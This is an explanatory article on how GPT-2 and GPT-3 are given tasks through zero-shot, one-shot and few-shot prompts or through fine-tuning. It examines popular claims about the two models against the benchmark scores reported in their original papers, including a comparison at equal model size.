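# Zero-Shot, Few-Shot and Fine-Tuned Language Models: How GPT-2 and GPT-3 Are Compared and Where the Comparison Fails

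## The two models and the four ways to give them a task

The American company OpenAI announced the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. According to popular accounts, GPT-3 can do a new task from a single prompt, while GPT-2 first needs further training on a large body of text from the relevant field. This contrast conflates several things, and separating them requires first explaining what such a model computes and what it means to give it a task.

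### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the model's unit of text, often a word or part of a word; GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 of them. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The model is a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. Before training, the parameters are close to random, and so are the model's predictions. During pretraining, the network processes a huge quantity of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty at "Paris" is 0.69 if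 the network gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. The training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Because the text supplies the right answer at every step, nobody has to label it, so pretraining can use billions of words.

To produce text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. The prompt is the text the user supplies at the start. It can be no longer than the context window, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3.

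In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain why a model that continues text should be able to translate. A translation exercise can be written as one string containing the words "translate to french", then an English text, then the French text. A translator needs the probability of an output given an input and a task, and in this string the input and the task are earlier tokens. A model that predicted every token of such strings perfectly would also predict the French part perfectly, so in principle it would need no separate training in translation. Radford and colleagues concede that this setting is "slightly toy". In their preliminary experiments with it, large enough models did learn several tasks at once, but much more slowly than models trained on the tasks directly.

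GPT-2 was based on the idea that web pages contain demonstrations of tasks, even though they aren't written as exercises. In one example that Radford and colleagues found in the training text, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Predicting that last word requires knowing a little French. If the model has learned enough from passages like this during pretraining, a user can get a translation by writing the beginning of a text whose natural continuation is the translation. The cue doesn't have to be an instruction. To get summaries from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and had the model continue the text.

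### English to French, four ways

The terms now in general use come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes four settings and illustrates them with translation from English to French. In the examples below, the word to translate is "cheese", and the word pairs are illustrative.

| Setting | What the model reads when asked | Solved examples of the task | Do the parameters change? |
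|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French: cheese => | none | no |
| One-shot | Translate English to French: bread => pain, cheese => | one, in the prompt | no |
| Few-shot | Translate English to French: bread => pain, milk => lait, apple => pomme, cheese => | typically 10 to 100, in the prompt | no |
| Fine-tuning | cheese => | typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, in an earlier round of training | yes |

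In the first three rows, the model's parameters θ stay the same. The model conditions on the K solved examples, or demonstrations, as part of its input text, computing p_θ(French | instruction, K pairs, English). If the demonstrations help, they do so only while they are in the prompt, so they have to be included again with the next question. At 40 tokens a pair, 50 sentence pairs nearly fill GPT-3's context window, and only a handful of demonstrations fit if each includes a long passage to read. Brown and colleagues named this effect in-context learning, meaning that the model does better at a task because of what the prompt contains. They left open whether the model learns a new skill from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in pretraining.

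Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples, here English words or sentences paired with the correct French. For each pair, it adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the model gives to the correct translation. The result is a different model, with parameters θ′, that computes p_θ′(French | English) without needing the prompt to specify the task. Each task requires its own fine-tuned copy, which has to be stored and run.

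A zero-shot test partly measures how well the model guesses what the questioner wants. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which a person could fail by not knowing which columns the table should have. One demonstration removes most of that uncertainty. They keep one-shot as a separate setting because it resembles how people often give each other tasks, with an instruction and one worked example.

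The terms "few-shot learning" and "zero-shot" are both easy to misread. The word "learning" makes few-shot learning sound like training on a small dataset. *Operationalizing and Implementing Pretrained, Large Artificial Intelligence Linguistic Models*, an article on GPT-3 in health care, wrongly says that the zero-, one- and few-shot methods "involve training a model on significantly smaller amounts of training data", when they involve no training at all. "Zero-shot" changed its meaning between the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Radford and colleagues used it for any test that left the model's parameters unchanged, even when the prompt contained solved examples. Their translation test gave GPT-2 a series of pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" before the sentence to translate, and their question-answering test also opened with examples. By the 2020 definitions, both are few-shot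 tests. Brown and colleagues point out the ambiguity in a footnote, which is easy to miss, and a reader who applies the newer meaning to the older paper will wrongly conclude that nobody ever showed GPT-2 an example.

"Fine-tuning" also has two meanings. Many writers use it both for training on labelled examples and for further training on unlabelled text from one field, such as medical papers or legal judgments. Domain training is a clearer name for the second. *Generate, Annotate, and Learn* (2021), for instance, "fine-tunes" GPT-2 on task datasets with the labels removed. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, a hobbyist's tutorial, trains the smallest GPT-2 on 117 MB of verse from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books. Domain training continues pretraining on a narrower range of text. For the translation task, it might mean training the model on French novels with no English beside them.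 The model would then write better French, but the novels would not teach it which French sentence goes with which English one, as labelled examples would. The distinction is not strict, since unlabelled text sometimes contains its own demonstrations, as the perfume remark does. Raw text in a field is often freely available, while somebody usually has to write or check each labelled example.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

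OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text. This text, called WebText, came from about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of the model, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Citing the risk of misuse, OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages. It released the full model's code and parameters later in 2019.

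GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, a little over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It was the largest of eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from a filtered web crawl, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of WebText. GPT-2's 40 GB is the size of a text collection, perhaps 10 billion tokens at four bytes each, while GPT-3's 300 billion tokens is the amount of text processed in training, some of it more than once. GPT-3 was still trained on far more text, so the largest GPT-2 and GPT-3 models differ in both size and training text.

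GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same design. Both are Transformers, a kind of neural network in which the prediction at each position can draw on the tokens before it. The main difference is that GPT-3 does some of this with a pattern that needs less computation. Brown and colleagues describe their training approach as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

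But access changed a great deal. Anyone with a suitable computer could download GPT-2 and train it further. GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's machines. Outside users sent prompts to a paid service and got text back, and when the service launched in mid-2020, it offered no way to train the model. So people tended to retrain GPT-2 for a particular task but had to write a prompt for GPT-3. This difference probably shaped the two models' reputations as much as any benchmark did.

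### The popular contrast and its four claims

Reputable publications repeat the contrast. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3's larger scale let it perform tasks with few or no training examples, an ability "mostly absent in the much smaller GPT-2". Kalyan (2023), in *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4*, contrasts GPT-1 and GPT-2, which rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) for particular tasks, with GPT-3 and its "training-free in-context learning". *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) states that GPT-2, like Google's BERT model, needs "finetuning on specific tasks using thousands of examples".

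Other accounts have it the other way round. In *AIGC In China* (2023) the core idea of GPT-2 is to do away with the fine-tuning that GPT-1 had needed, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits GPT-2 with showing that one language model could serve many tasks without any update. These descriptions cannot all be right about the same model. Part of the disagreement goes away once the contrast is broken into the separate claims inside it:

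1. GPT-3 handles new tasks from one prompt.
2. GPT-2 cannot.
3. GPT-2 therefore needs a large corpus of text from the domain.
4. A large enough general model makes fine-tuning unnecessary.

The first claim is imprecise about what a prompt contains. A single prompt can include many examples, and the results that made GPT-3 famous mostly came from prompts with dozens of them. Scores were usually lower when the prompt gave only an instruction.

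The second claim treats poor performance as inability. Radford and colleagues built GPT-2 to do tasks without further training, and tested it that way on reading comprehension, summarisation, translation and question answering. It did most of these badly. They judged its performance without further training "still far from use-able", and Brown and colleagues later described results from the approach as "far inferior to fine-tuning". Both papers support saying that GPT-2 does such tasks poorly, but whether it is unable to do them depends on the task and on how one asks.

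The third claim would not follow even if the second were true. A model that fails at a task when prompted may need labelled examples of the task rather than a large corpus in the field. OpenAI also reported evidence against the claim in its GPT-2 announcement. GPT-2 beat models trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books when tested on text from those domains, without using their specialised training sets. The claim does describe what many users did, especially those who wanted a style more than an answer. In the undergraduate thesis *Romantic-Computing*, Horishny (2022) trained GPT-2 on 628 poems by Byron and Shelley, about 5 MB of text, and compared its output with that of GPT-3, which had no extra training. Horishny gave GPT-2 opening words to continue, such as "Roses are red", and instructed GPT-3 to write in the style of Shelley or of the Romantic movement. The two scored similarly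 on an automatic measure of fluency and coherence, at 0.36 and 0.39, but GPT-3 kept the length of its lines much more even. The comparison therefore doesn't show what GPT-2 would have done with the instruction, or GPT-3 with the poems, because the model, training and prompt all differed.

Horishny nevertheless states the fourth conclusion explicitly, writing that GPT-3 "completely eliminates the need for fine-tuning". Brown and colleagues did not go that far. They left fine-tuning GPT-3 for future work and reported that its few-shot scores only sometimes matched those of the best fine-tuned systems. *Understanding Emails and Drafting Responses* (Thiergart, Huber and Übellacker, 2021) introduces GPT-3 under a heading that includes the phrase "Does Not Require Training". But it later finds GPT-3 more expensive and less accurate than fine-tuned models at sorting emails into categories, and recommends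 fine-tuned models wherever training data exist.

Both models are long superseded. OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and by November 2026 it was recommending the GPT-6.2 family in its changelog. The fourth claim still guides the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. In its developer guide, OpenAI advises writing clear instructions and adding a few example outputs, and it is now winding down its fine-tuning platform.

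## What the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers tested

The popular contrast between the two models includes two claims about test results, that GPT-3 handles new tasks from one prompt and that GPT-2 cannot. Most of the evidence is in the papers that introduced the models, which share enough tasks for a comparison. But a score means little unless you know what text the model was given, and the two papers use "zero-shot" for different amounts of help.

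### GPT-2's prompts, test by test

Radford and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-2 for any of their tests. For each task, they gave the model a text that a correct answer would naturally continue, and some of these texts contained much more information about the task than others.

CoQA tests reading comprehension through a conversation about a passage, in which some questions ("Why?") make sense only in light of earlier ones. GPT-2's prompt contained the passage, the earlier questions with their answers, the new question and the marker "A:". In one example, the passage describes the torch relay before the 2008 Olympics, and the ninth question is whether the relay climbed any mountains. GPT-2 answered "Everest". Of the four people who answered the same question, three wrote "yes" and one wrote "unknown".

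The measure for CoQA is F1, which is based on the words an answer shares with a reference answer. If P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R), usually multiplied by 100. A model that writes "Olympic Games" where the reference has "birthplace of Olympic Games" gets P = 1 and R = 0.5, so an F1 of 67. "Everest" scores 0 against "yes", although it shows some grasp of the question. GPT-2 averaged 55, which matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. People score 89, and a fine-tuned system built on Google's BERT came close to that. Radford and colleagues examined GPT-2's answers and found that it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

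The summarisation prompt contained no solved examples, only a news article and "TL;DR:". GPT-2 wrote 100 tokens, and the first three sentences counted as its summary. ROUGE, the usual measure, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on it. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, the article's first three sentences scored 31.6, and the best trained system of the time scored 32.8. When Radford and colleagues removed "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the cue helped, but only enough to raise the model to about the level of random selection. The summaries also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

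GPT-2's translation prompt contained solved examples, each a pair of sentences joined by an equals sign. The paper does not say how many pairs it used. The prompt ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign, and the first sentence GPT-2 then wrote was taken as its translation. The translations were scored with BLEU, the standard measure, which compares the short word sequences in a translation with those in a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its match in an automatically built word list. It scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system that had learned without paired sentences scored 33.5. GPT-2 could already write English, which explains part of the gap between the two directions and why its mistranslations could still read like English. For example, one French test sentence is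 about a man whose free hernia surgery would let him work again, which GPT-2 translated as "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel". The results surprised Radford and colleagues because they had deliberately filtered out web pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 MB of French in the training text.

The prompt for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, also opened with example questions and short answers, so that GPT-2 could pick up the style the test expected. GPT-2 had no documents to consult. Its answers were scored by exact match, which requires the same words as a reference answer, apart from minor differences such as capitalization. GPT-2 got 4.1% right. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where) gets 1.0%, which the smallest of the four GPT-2 models did not exceed. Systems that could look things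 up scored between 30 and 50%. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions without references and got 14 right, though the footnote that reports this first gives the number as 17. On the 1% of questions where GPT-2 gave its answer the highest probability, its accuracy was 63.1%.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that people can guess the word only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 continued the text and was right 52.66% of the time. The prompt did not indicate that the next word had to end the sentence, so most of GPT-2's errors were reasonable next words that could not end it. To build this requirement into the scoring, Radford and colleagues added a stop-word filter, which excludes common words that usually lead on to more text. The score rose to 63.24%, four points above the previous best.

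GPT-2 did best on the tests closest to its pretraining. In a Winograd schema, the reader has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. One schema says that Grace was happy to trade her sweater for someone's jacket and that she thinks it looks dowdy on her, where "it" could be either garment. The model tries each noun in place of "it" and picks the one that makes the rest of the sentence more probable. GPT-2 chose correctly in 70.7% of 273 cases, seven points better than any earlier system. It also set records on seven of eight tests of plain next-word prediction. These tests measure perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words, so lower is better. GPT-2 set no record on the eighth test, a collection whose compilers had shuffled its sentences, which removes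 the long-range structure that the model could otherwise use.

### Zero training or zero examples

Radford and colleagues called all of these results zero-shot because GPT-2 had not been trained on the tasks. Brown and colleagues classified results by the number of demonstrations in the prompt. By that definition, only summarisation, LAMBADA and the Winograd schemas are zero-shot, while translation and Natural Questions are few-shot. CoQA falls in between, because its prompt has no solved examples about other passages but does include answered questions about the same passage, which show the model what an answer looks like.

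Brown and colleagues define their other terms in the footnote on this ambiguity. They use "meta-learning" for the whole method, in which the model builds up skills in pretraining and then applies them to the task its prompt sets. "In-context learning" refers only to the second stage, and "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" indicate how many demonstrations the model gets there. Later writers mostly adopted this way of counting, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses it.

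In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues cited the GPT-2 paper as an earlier attempt at in-context learning. They gave GPT-2's scores on CoQA and Natural Questions as evidence that the method was still weak, and set out to test whether a much larger model would do better.

### The shared tasks side by side

The table gives both models' scores on the tasks the two papers share. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the summarisation test.

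| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | % correct | 52.7, or 63.2 with the filter | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | F1 | 55 (earlier answers in prompt) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions | % exact match | 4.1 (example pairs in prompt) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| English to French | BLEU | 5 (example pairs in prompt) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
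| French to English | BLEU | 11.5 (example pairs in prompt) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Winograd schemas | % correct | 70.7 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| Penn Treebank (old newspaper text) | perplexity, lower is better | 35.8 | 20.5 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-2's 4.1% on Natural Questions is labelled zero-shot, but its prompt contained examples, so GPT-3's few-shot 29.9% is a fairer comparison than its zero-shot 14.6%. Using the few-shot score doubles the ratio between the models from about 3.5 to about 7. In translation into French, the same change widens the gap from 20 BLEU points to nearly 28. A lack of examples therefore doesn't explain GPT-2's low scores on these tasks, though GPT-3 probably had more of them, with 64 in each few-shot prompt and a context window twice as long. GPT-3 was also trained on much more French, because its training text did not exclude other languages.

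Some of GPT-3's zero-shot prompts also include answered questions. The CoQA prompt in the GPT-3 paper gives a passage about Helsinki and three answered questions about the city before the one GPT-3 must answer. These questions are part of the test item, so they appear even when there are zero demonstrations. GPT-3's score of 81.5 and GPT-2's score of 55 are therefore comparable, and the 26-point gap is not due to only one model getting examples.

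In GPT-3's translation tests, the prompt format changed along with the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt was a question of the form "What is the French translation of", followed by the sentence. The one-shot and few-shot prompts used the sentence followed by an equals sign, much as GPT-2's had. The gain from 21.2 to 33.7 in French to English between the zero-shot and one-shot settings therefore combines the effects of one example and a new format. The GPT-3 paper has no results that separate the two, so the full 12.5-point gain shouldn't be attributed to the example alone.

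### One prompt is not one demonstration

GPT-3 received a single prompt per question in all three settings, whether the prompt contained no demonstrations, one or a hundred. The claim that "GPT-3 can do the task from a single prompt" is therefore true of every score in the GPT-3 paper, including those that used 100 solved examples. People who repeat the claim usually mean a prompt with only an instruction, or perhaps an instruction and one example, and those results are in the zero-shot and one-shot columns.

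This matters much more for some tasks than for others. In the next table, K is the number of demonstrations in the few-shot prompt, and scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | K | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 64 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 50 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
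| Adding four-digit numbers | 50 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 100 | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with its letters cycled | 100 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Word analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 20 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| School science questions (ARC Challenge) | 50 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

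The WebQuestions results are the clearest evidence that an instruction alone is not enough. GPT-3 answered 14.4% of the questions correctly with no demonstrations and 41.5% with 64, compared with 37.4% for a fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Sixty-four answered questions can hardly supply the facts needed for the test, so GPT-3 must already have had many of those facts in its parameters but failed to give them in a form that was marked correct. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the expected style of answer, differ from most of GPT-3's training text.

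Few-shot examples may help partly by showing GPT-3 the expected answer format, since the tests differ in which answers they accept. A TriviaQA question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase* has more than a dozen accepted answers, including "duchamp" and "R.Mutt". In the GPT-3 paper's Natural Questions example, about who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, the target is the actress's full birth name, her dates and then her stage name, a format that a model is unlikely to guess from the question alone. From zero-shot to few-shot, GPT-3's score rose only 7 points on TriviaQA but doubled on Natural Questions.

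On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored lower with one demonstration than with none at every model size. The largest model scored 76.2% when it simply continued the passage. For the one-shot and few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank, with the passage, a gap, an arrow and then the missing word. With one solved passage in that format, accuracy fell to 72.5%, and with 15 it rose to 86.4%. Brown and colleagues guess that a model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. Enough demonstrations served the same purpose as the hand-made filter that Radford and colleagues had used for GPT-2, because each one showed that the answer was a single word that ended the sentence.

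The prompt for each word puzzle gave an instruction, such as to unscramble the letters into a word, followed by the puzzle, such as "skicts =" (the answer is "sticks"). Given only this prompt, GPT-3 almost never succeeded. With one demonstration, it correctly removed inserted symbols, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", 45.4% of the time, and with a hundred, 67.2%. Accuracy on reversed words stayed below 1% whatever the prompt contained, so adding demonstrations does not always help. All of these puzzles require breaking up tokens, which are often whole chunks of words. Because the puzzles are artificial, Brown and colleagues interpreted the scores as a sign of real learning from the prompt, but others have since disputed this.

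On other tasks, the number of demonstrations hardly mattered. Scores on ARC Challenge and the Winograd schemas varied by less than two points, and the few-shot scores were about the same as the zero-shot scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a story or a set of instructions, GPT-3 scored 78.9% zero-shot, 78.1% one-shot and 79.3% few-shot. Two-digit addition needed one example but no more. For tasks like these, the popular phrase is accurate, and a user with one good prompt and no labelled data loses little or nothing.

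The context window limited K, the number of demonstrations in a prompt. It had room for 100 demonstrations of a single-word puzzle but only five of QuAC, in which each item includes a passage and a dialogue. The phrase "zero to few training examples" in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* therefore covers everything from a bare instruction to several pages of worked answers. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 scored 14% with no demonstrations and 42% with many.

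### Tasks where demonstrations did not rescue GPT-3

GPT-3 failed some tasks with every prompt that Brown and colleagues tried. The best known is WiC (Word-in-Context), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. One item uses "outfitter" for someone who provides everything for a safari and for someone who sells walking boots, and the expected answer is "no". With 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where random guessing would average 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings, and none did much better. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, with about 300 million parameters, scored 69.6%.

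ANLI tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing scores about 33%. The test's three rounds consist of items chosen to fool language models. With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 36.8% on the first round and 34.0% on the second, against 73.8% and 50.7% for the best fine-tuned systems. On the third, it scored almost halfway between guessing and the best system's 48.3%. This is weak evidence of skill, because GPT-3 scored so close to guessing on the first two rounds.

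GPT-3 also did poorly on several reading tests. On the high-school questions in RACE, a set of English exams from Chinese schools, it scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%. On QuAC, its F1 was 44.3, compared with 74.4 for the best fine-tuned system, and it scored below a much older baseline. Brown and colleagues also noticed informally that GPT-3 struggled with everyday physics questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?", even though it had beaten the previous record on PIQA, a benchmark for such questions.

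Brown and colleagues offer a possible reason for GPT-3's weakness on WiC and ANLI, which both require comparing two pieces of text. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first text without any information about the second. BERT and similar models use the context on both sides of every word. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it, and the results don't show whether a larger left-to-right model would have the same trouble. They show only that, for some tasks that small fine-tuned models handled in 2020, none of the prompts GPT-3's developers tried worked well enough.

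### Against models with thousands of labelled examples

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks with a single average score. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations for each task. BERT-Large, fine-tuned on about 125,000 labelled examples, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

GPT-3's average lead of 2.8 points over BERT-Large on SuperGLUE comes from four wins and four losses. Three of the wins were large: 92.0 against 70.6% on choosing the cause or effect of an event (COPA), 90.2 against 71.3% on filling a gap in a summary of a news story (ReCoRD), and 80.1 against 64.6% on a version of the Winograd schemas. Two of the losses were small, a point on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and under three on deciding whether one sentence implies another (RTE). GPT-3 lost by more on CB, where the model judges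 whether a statement is true, false or neither in light of a short text (75.6 against 83.6%), and by 20 points on WiC. Because the gaps reach about 20 points in both directions, someone choosing a model for one task would learn more from that task's scores than from the average.

GPT-3's SuperGLUE score also rose with the number of demonstrations. On the development set, which Brown and colleagues could score themselves, it averaged 58.2 with no demonstrations, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that GPT-3 overtook fine-tuned BERT-Large with fewer than eight examples per task, although the fine-tuned scores come from the separate test set and so aren't strictly comparable. GPT-3 needed far less labelled data for each task, but it had more than 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large and scored well below it when given only an instruction.

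GPT-3 mostly scored below the best fine-tuned systems, often by a lot, with a few exceptions. It answered 71.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without retrieving any documents, while the best fine-tuned system, which could search 21 million documents, answered 68.0%. Even GPT-3's one-shot score matched that system's. On PIQA it scored 82.8%, compared with 79.4% for the best fine-tuned system, but Brown and colleagues marked this result with an asterisk because some of the source text may have been in its training data. Its translations into English scored close to those of specialised systems and in two cases higher, but Brown and colleagues doubted that the scores it beat were the best available.

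In *gpt 3 a disappointing paper*, a critic on LessWrong argues that these results should not have changed anyone's mind about fine-tuning. The critic had expected fine-tuned models to stay well ahead of prompted ones on most tasks, and they did, despite being far smaller. Fine-tuning GPT-3 would presumably have widened the gap. The GPT-3 paper did not test this, so in 2020 it was a forecast, though a reasonable one given how well T5 had done on SuperGLUE with 11 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues conjectured that a model of GPT-3's size that read in both directions would gain more from fine-tuning than GPT-3 would.

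## Comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3 at equal size

GPT-3's higher scores could come from its size or from OpenAI's changes to the training text, the amount of training and parts of the design. The GPT-3 paper helps separate size from the other changes because one of its eight models has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2's 1.5 billion. If that model beats GPT-2, size can't be the reason.

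### What changed besides size

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Scores most likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Few-shot scores, especially with long examples |
| Attention | Every layer draws on all earlier tokens | Every other layer draws only on nearby tokens | Unknown |
| Amount of training | Total not published; 40 GB of text | 300 billion tokens | All |
| Wikipedia | None | 3 billion tokens, about 3.4 passes | Natural Questions; next-word tests made from Wikipedia |
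| Other languages | About 10 MB of French | 7% of the words | Translation |
| Books | No separate collection | 16% of the training mix | LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels |

Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from WebText because so many test sets draw on Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues included Wikipedia in GPT-3's training text and went through it about 3.4 times, but covered less than half of their filtered web crawl. This matters most for Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with answers from Wikipedia pages. GPT-3's training text contained those pages, while GPT-2 could learn the same facts only from other sites. Brown and colleagues also left out four next-word prediction tests made from Wikipedia, on which GPT-2 had set records, because GPT-3's training text contained the tests.

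The difference in training text was even larger for translation. WebText contained 10 MB of French, about 1/500 of what researchers normally used for systems that learn to translate without paired sentences. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's tokens, which OpenAI had designed for almost entirely English text, and they suspect that this is why even the largest GPT-3 translated poorly into Romanian.

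The longer context window matters only when a prompt is long, so it can raise few-shot scores but should have little effect on zero-shot ones. Brown and colleagues did not compare their model with one that lacks the sparser attention, so their paper doesn't show whether that change helped or hurt.

The amount of training probably matters more than either. Radford and colleagues do not state how many tokens GPT-2 processed, but they report that all four sizes still underfit WebText and kept improving with more training. Each GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens, about thirty times the number in WebText.

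A change in training text can also change which prompts work. GPT-3's training mix contains a smaller share of news than GPT-2's. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often generated replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. They had to put three complete articles in the prompt to get GPT-3 to generate news articles reliably.

### The 1.3-billion-parameter model

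Brown and colleagues give scores for all eight models in an appendix. The next table compares the 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-2. Translation scores are BLEU, CoQA scores are F1, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3 1.3B, zero-shot | GPT-3 1.3B, one-shot | GPT-3 1.3B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4.1 (example pairs in prompt) | 4.4 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
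| CoQA | 55 (earlier answers in prompt) | 65.3 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| French to English | 11.5 (example pairs in prompt) | 3.1 | 26.3 | 31.1 |
| English to French | 5 (example pairs in prompt) | 2.2 | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| Winograd schemas | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 52.7, or 63.2 with the filter | 63.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| HellaSwag | not tested | 54.7 | 53.5 | 54.9 |

On Natural Questions, GPT-2's 4.1% should not be compared with the small GPT-3's zero-shot 4.4%, because GPT-2 had examples in its prompt. The right comparison is with the small GPT-3's few-shot 9.7%, or its one-shot 5.4% if GPT-2 had only one example. Radford and colleagues do not give the number. The small GPT-3 therefore answered between 1.3 and 2.4 times as many questions correctly as GPT-2. The largest GPT-3 scored 29.9%, about three times the small model's few-shot score. Both size and the other changes contributed to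 these gains, and the most likely candidate among the other changes is the addition of Wikipedia to the training data.

CoQA gives a cleaner result, because both prompts contained the passage and the earlier answers. GPT-3's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored ten points higher than GPT-2. Its 350-million-parameter model scored 55.0 with no demonstrations, matching GPT-2 with less than a quarter of the parameters. GPT-2 generated its answers by taking the most probable token at each step, whereas GPT-3 kept four candidate answers and chose among them at the end. This difference could account for some of the ten points, though probably not most.

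The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored below GPT-2 in translation when it had only an instruction, but one demonstration raised its score to more than twice GPT-2's. Much of that lead must come from the extra French in its training data. On the Winograd schemas, its six-point lead over GPT-2 amounts to 17 more correct answers out of 273.

The LAMBADA comparison depends on whether Brown and colleagues applied the stop-word filter that Radford and colleagues had used. If they did, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's 63.6% is about equal to GPT-2's 63.2%. If they didn't, it is about 11 points above GPT-2's unfiltered 52.7%. Brown and colleagues do not mention a filter for their zero-shot test, but they do not rule one out.

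GPT-2's perplexity on the missing words was 8.6. The GPT-3 model with the closest perplexity, 9.1, has 350 million parameters and got 54.3% of the words right, which is near GPT-2's unfiltered accuracy and far from its filtered one. If the two teams computed perplexity in the same way, these figures suggest that GPT-3's zero-shot scores are unfiltered and that the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with a perplexity of 5.4, was clearly better than GPT-2.

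GPT-2's paper has no HellaSwag score. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 40% for GPT-2 and 59% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Brown and colleagues measured 78.9% for the same GPT-3 model with no demonstrations, so Wizwand's figures must come from a different scoring rule. Its 40% for GPT-2 should therefore not be compared with the 54.7% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3.

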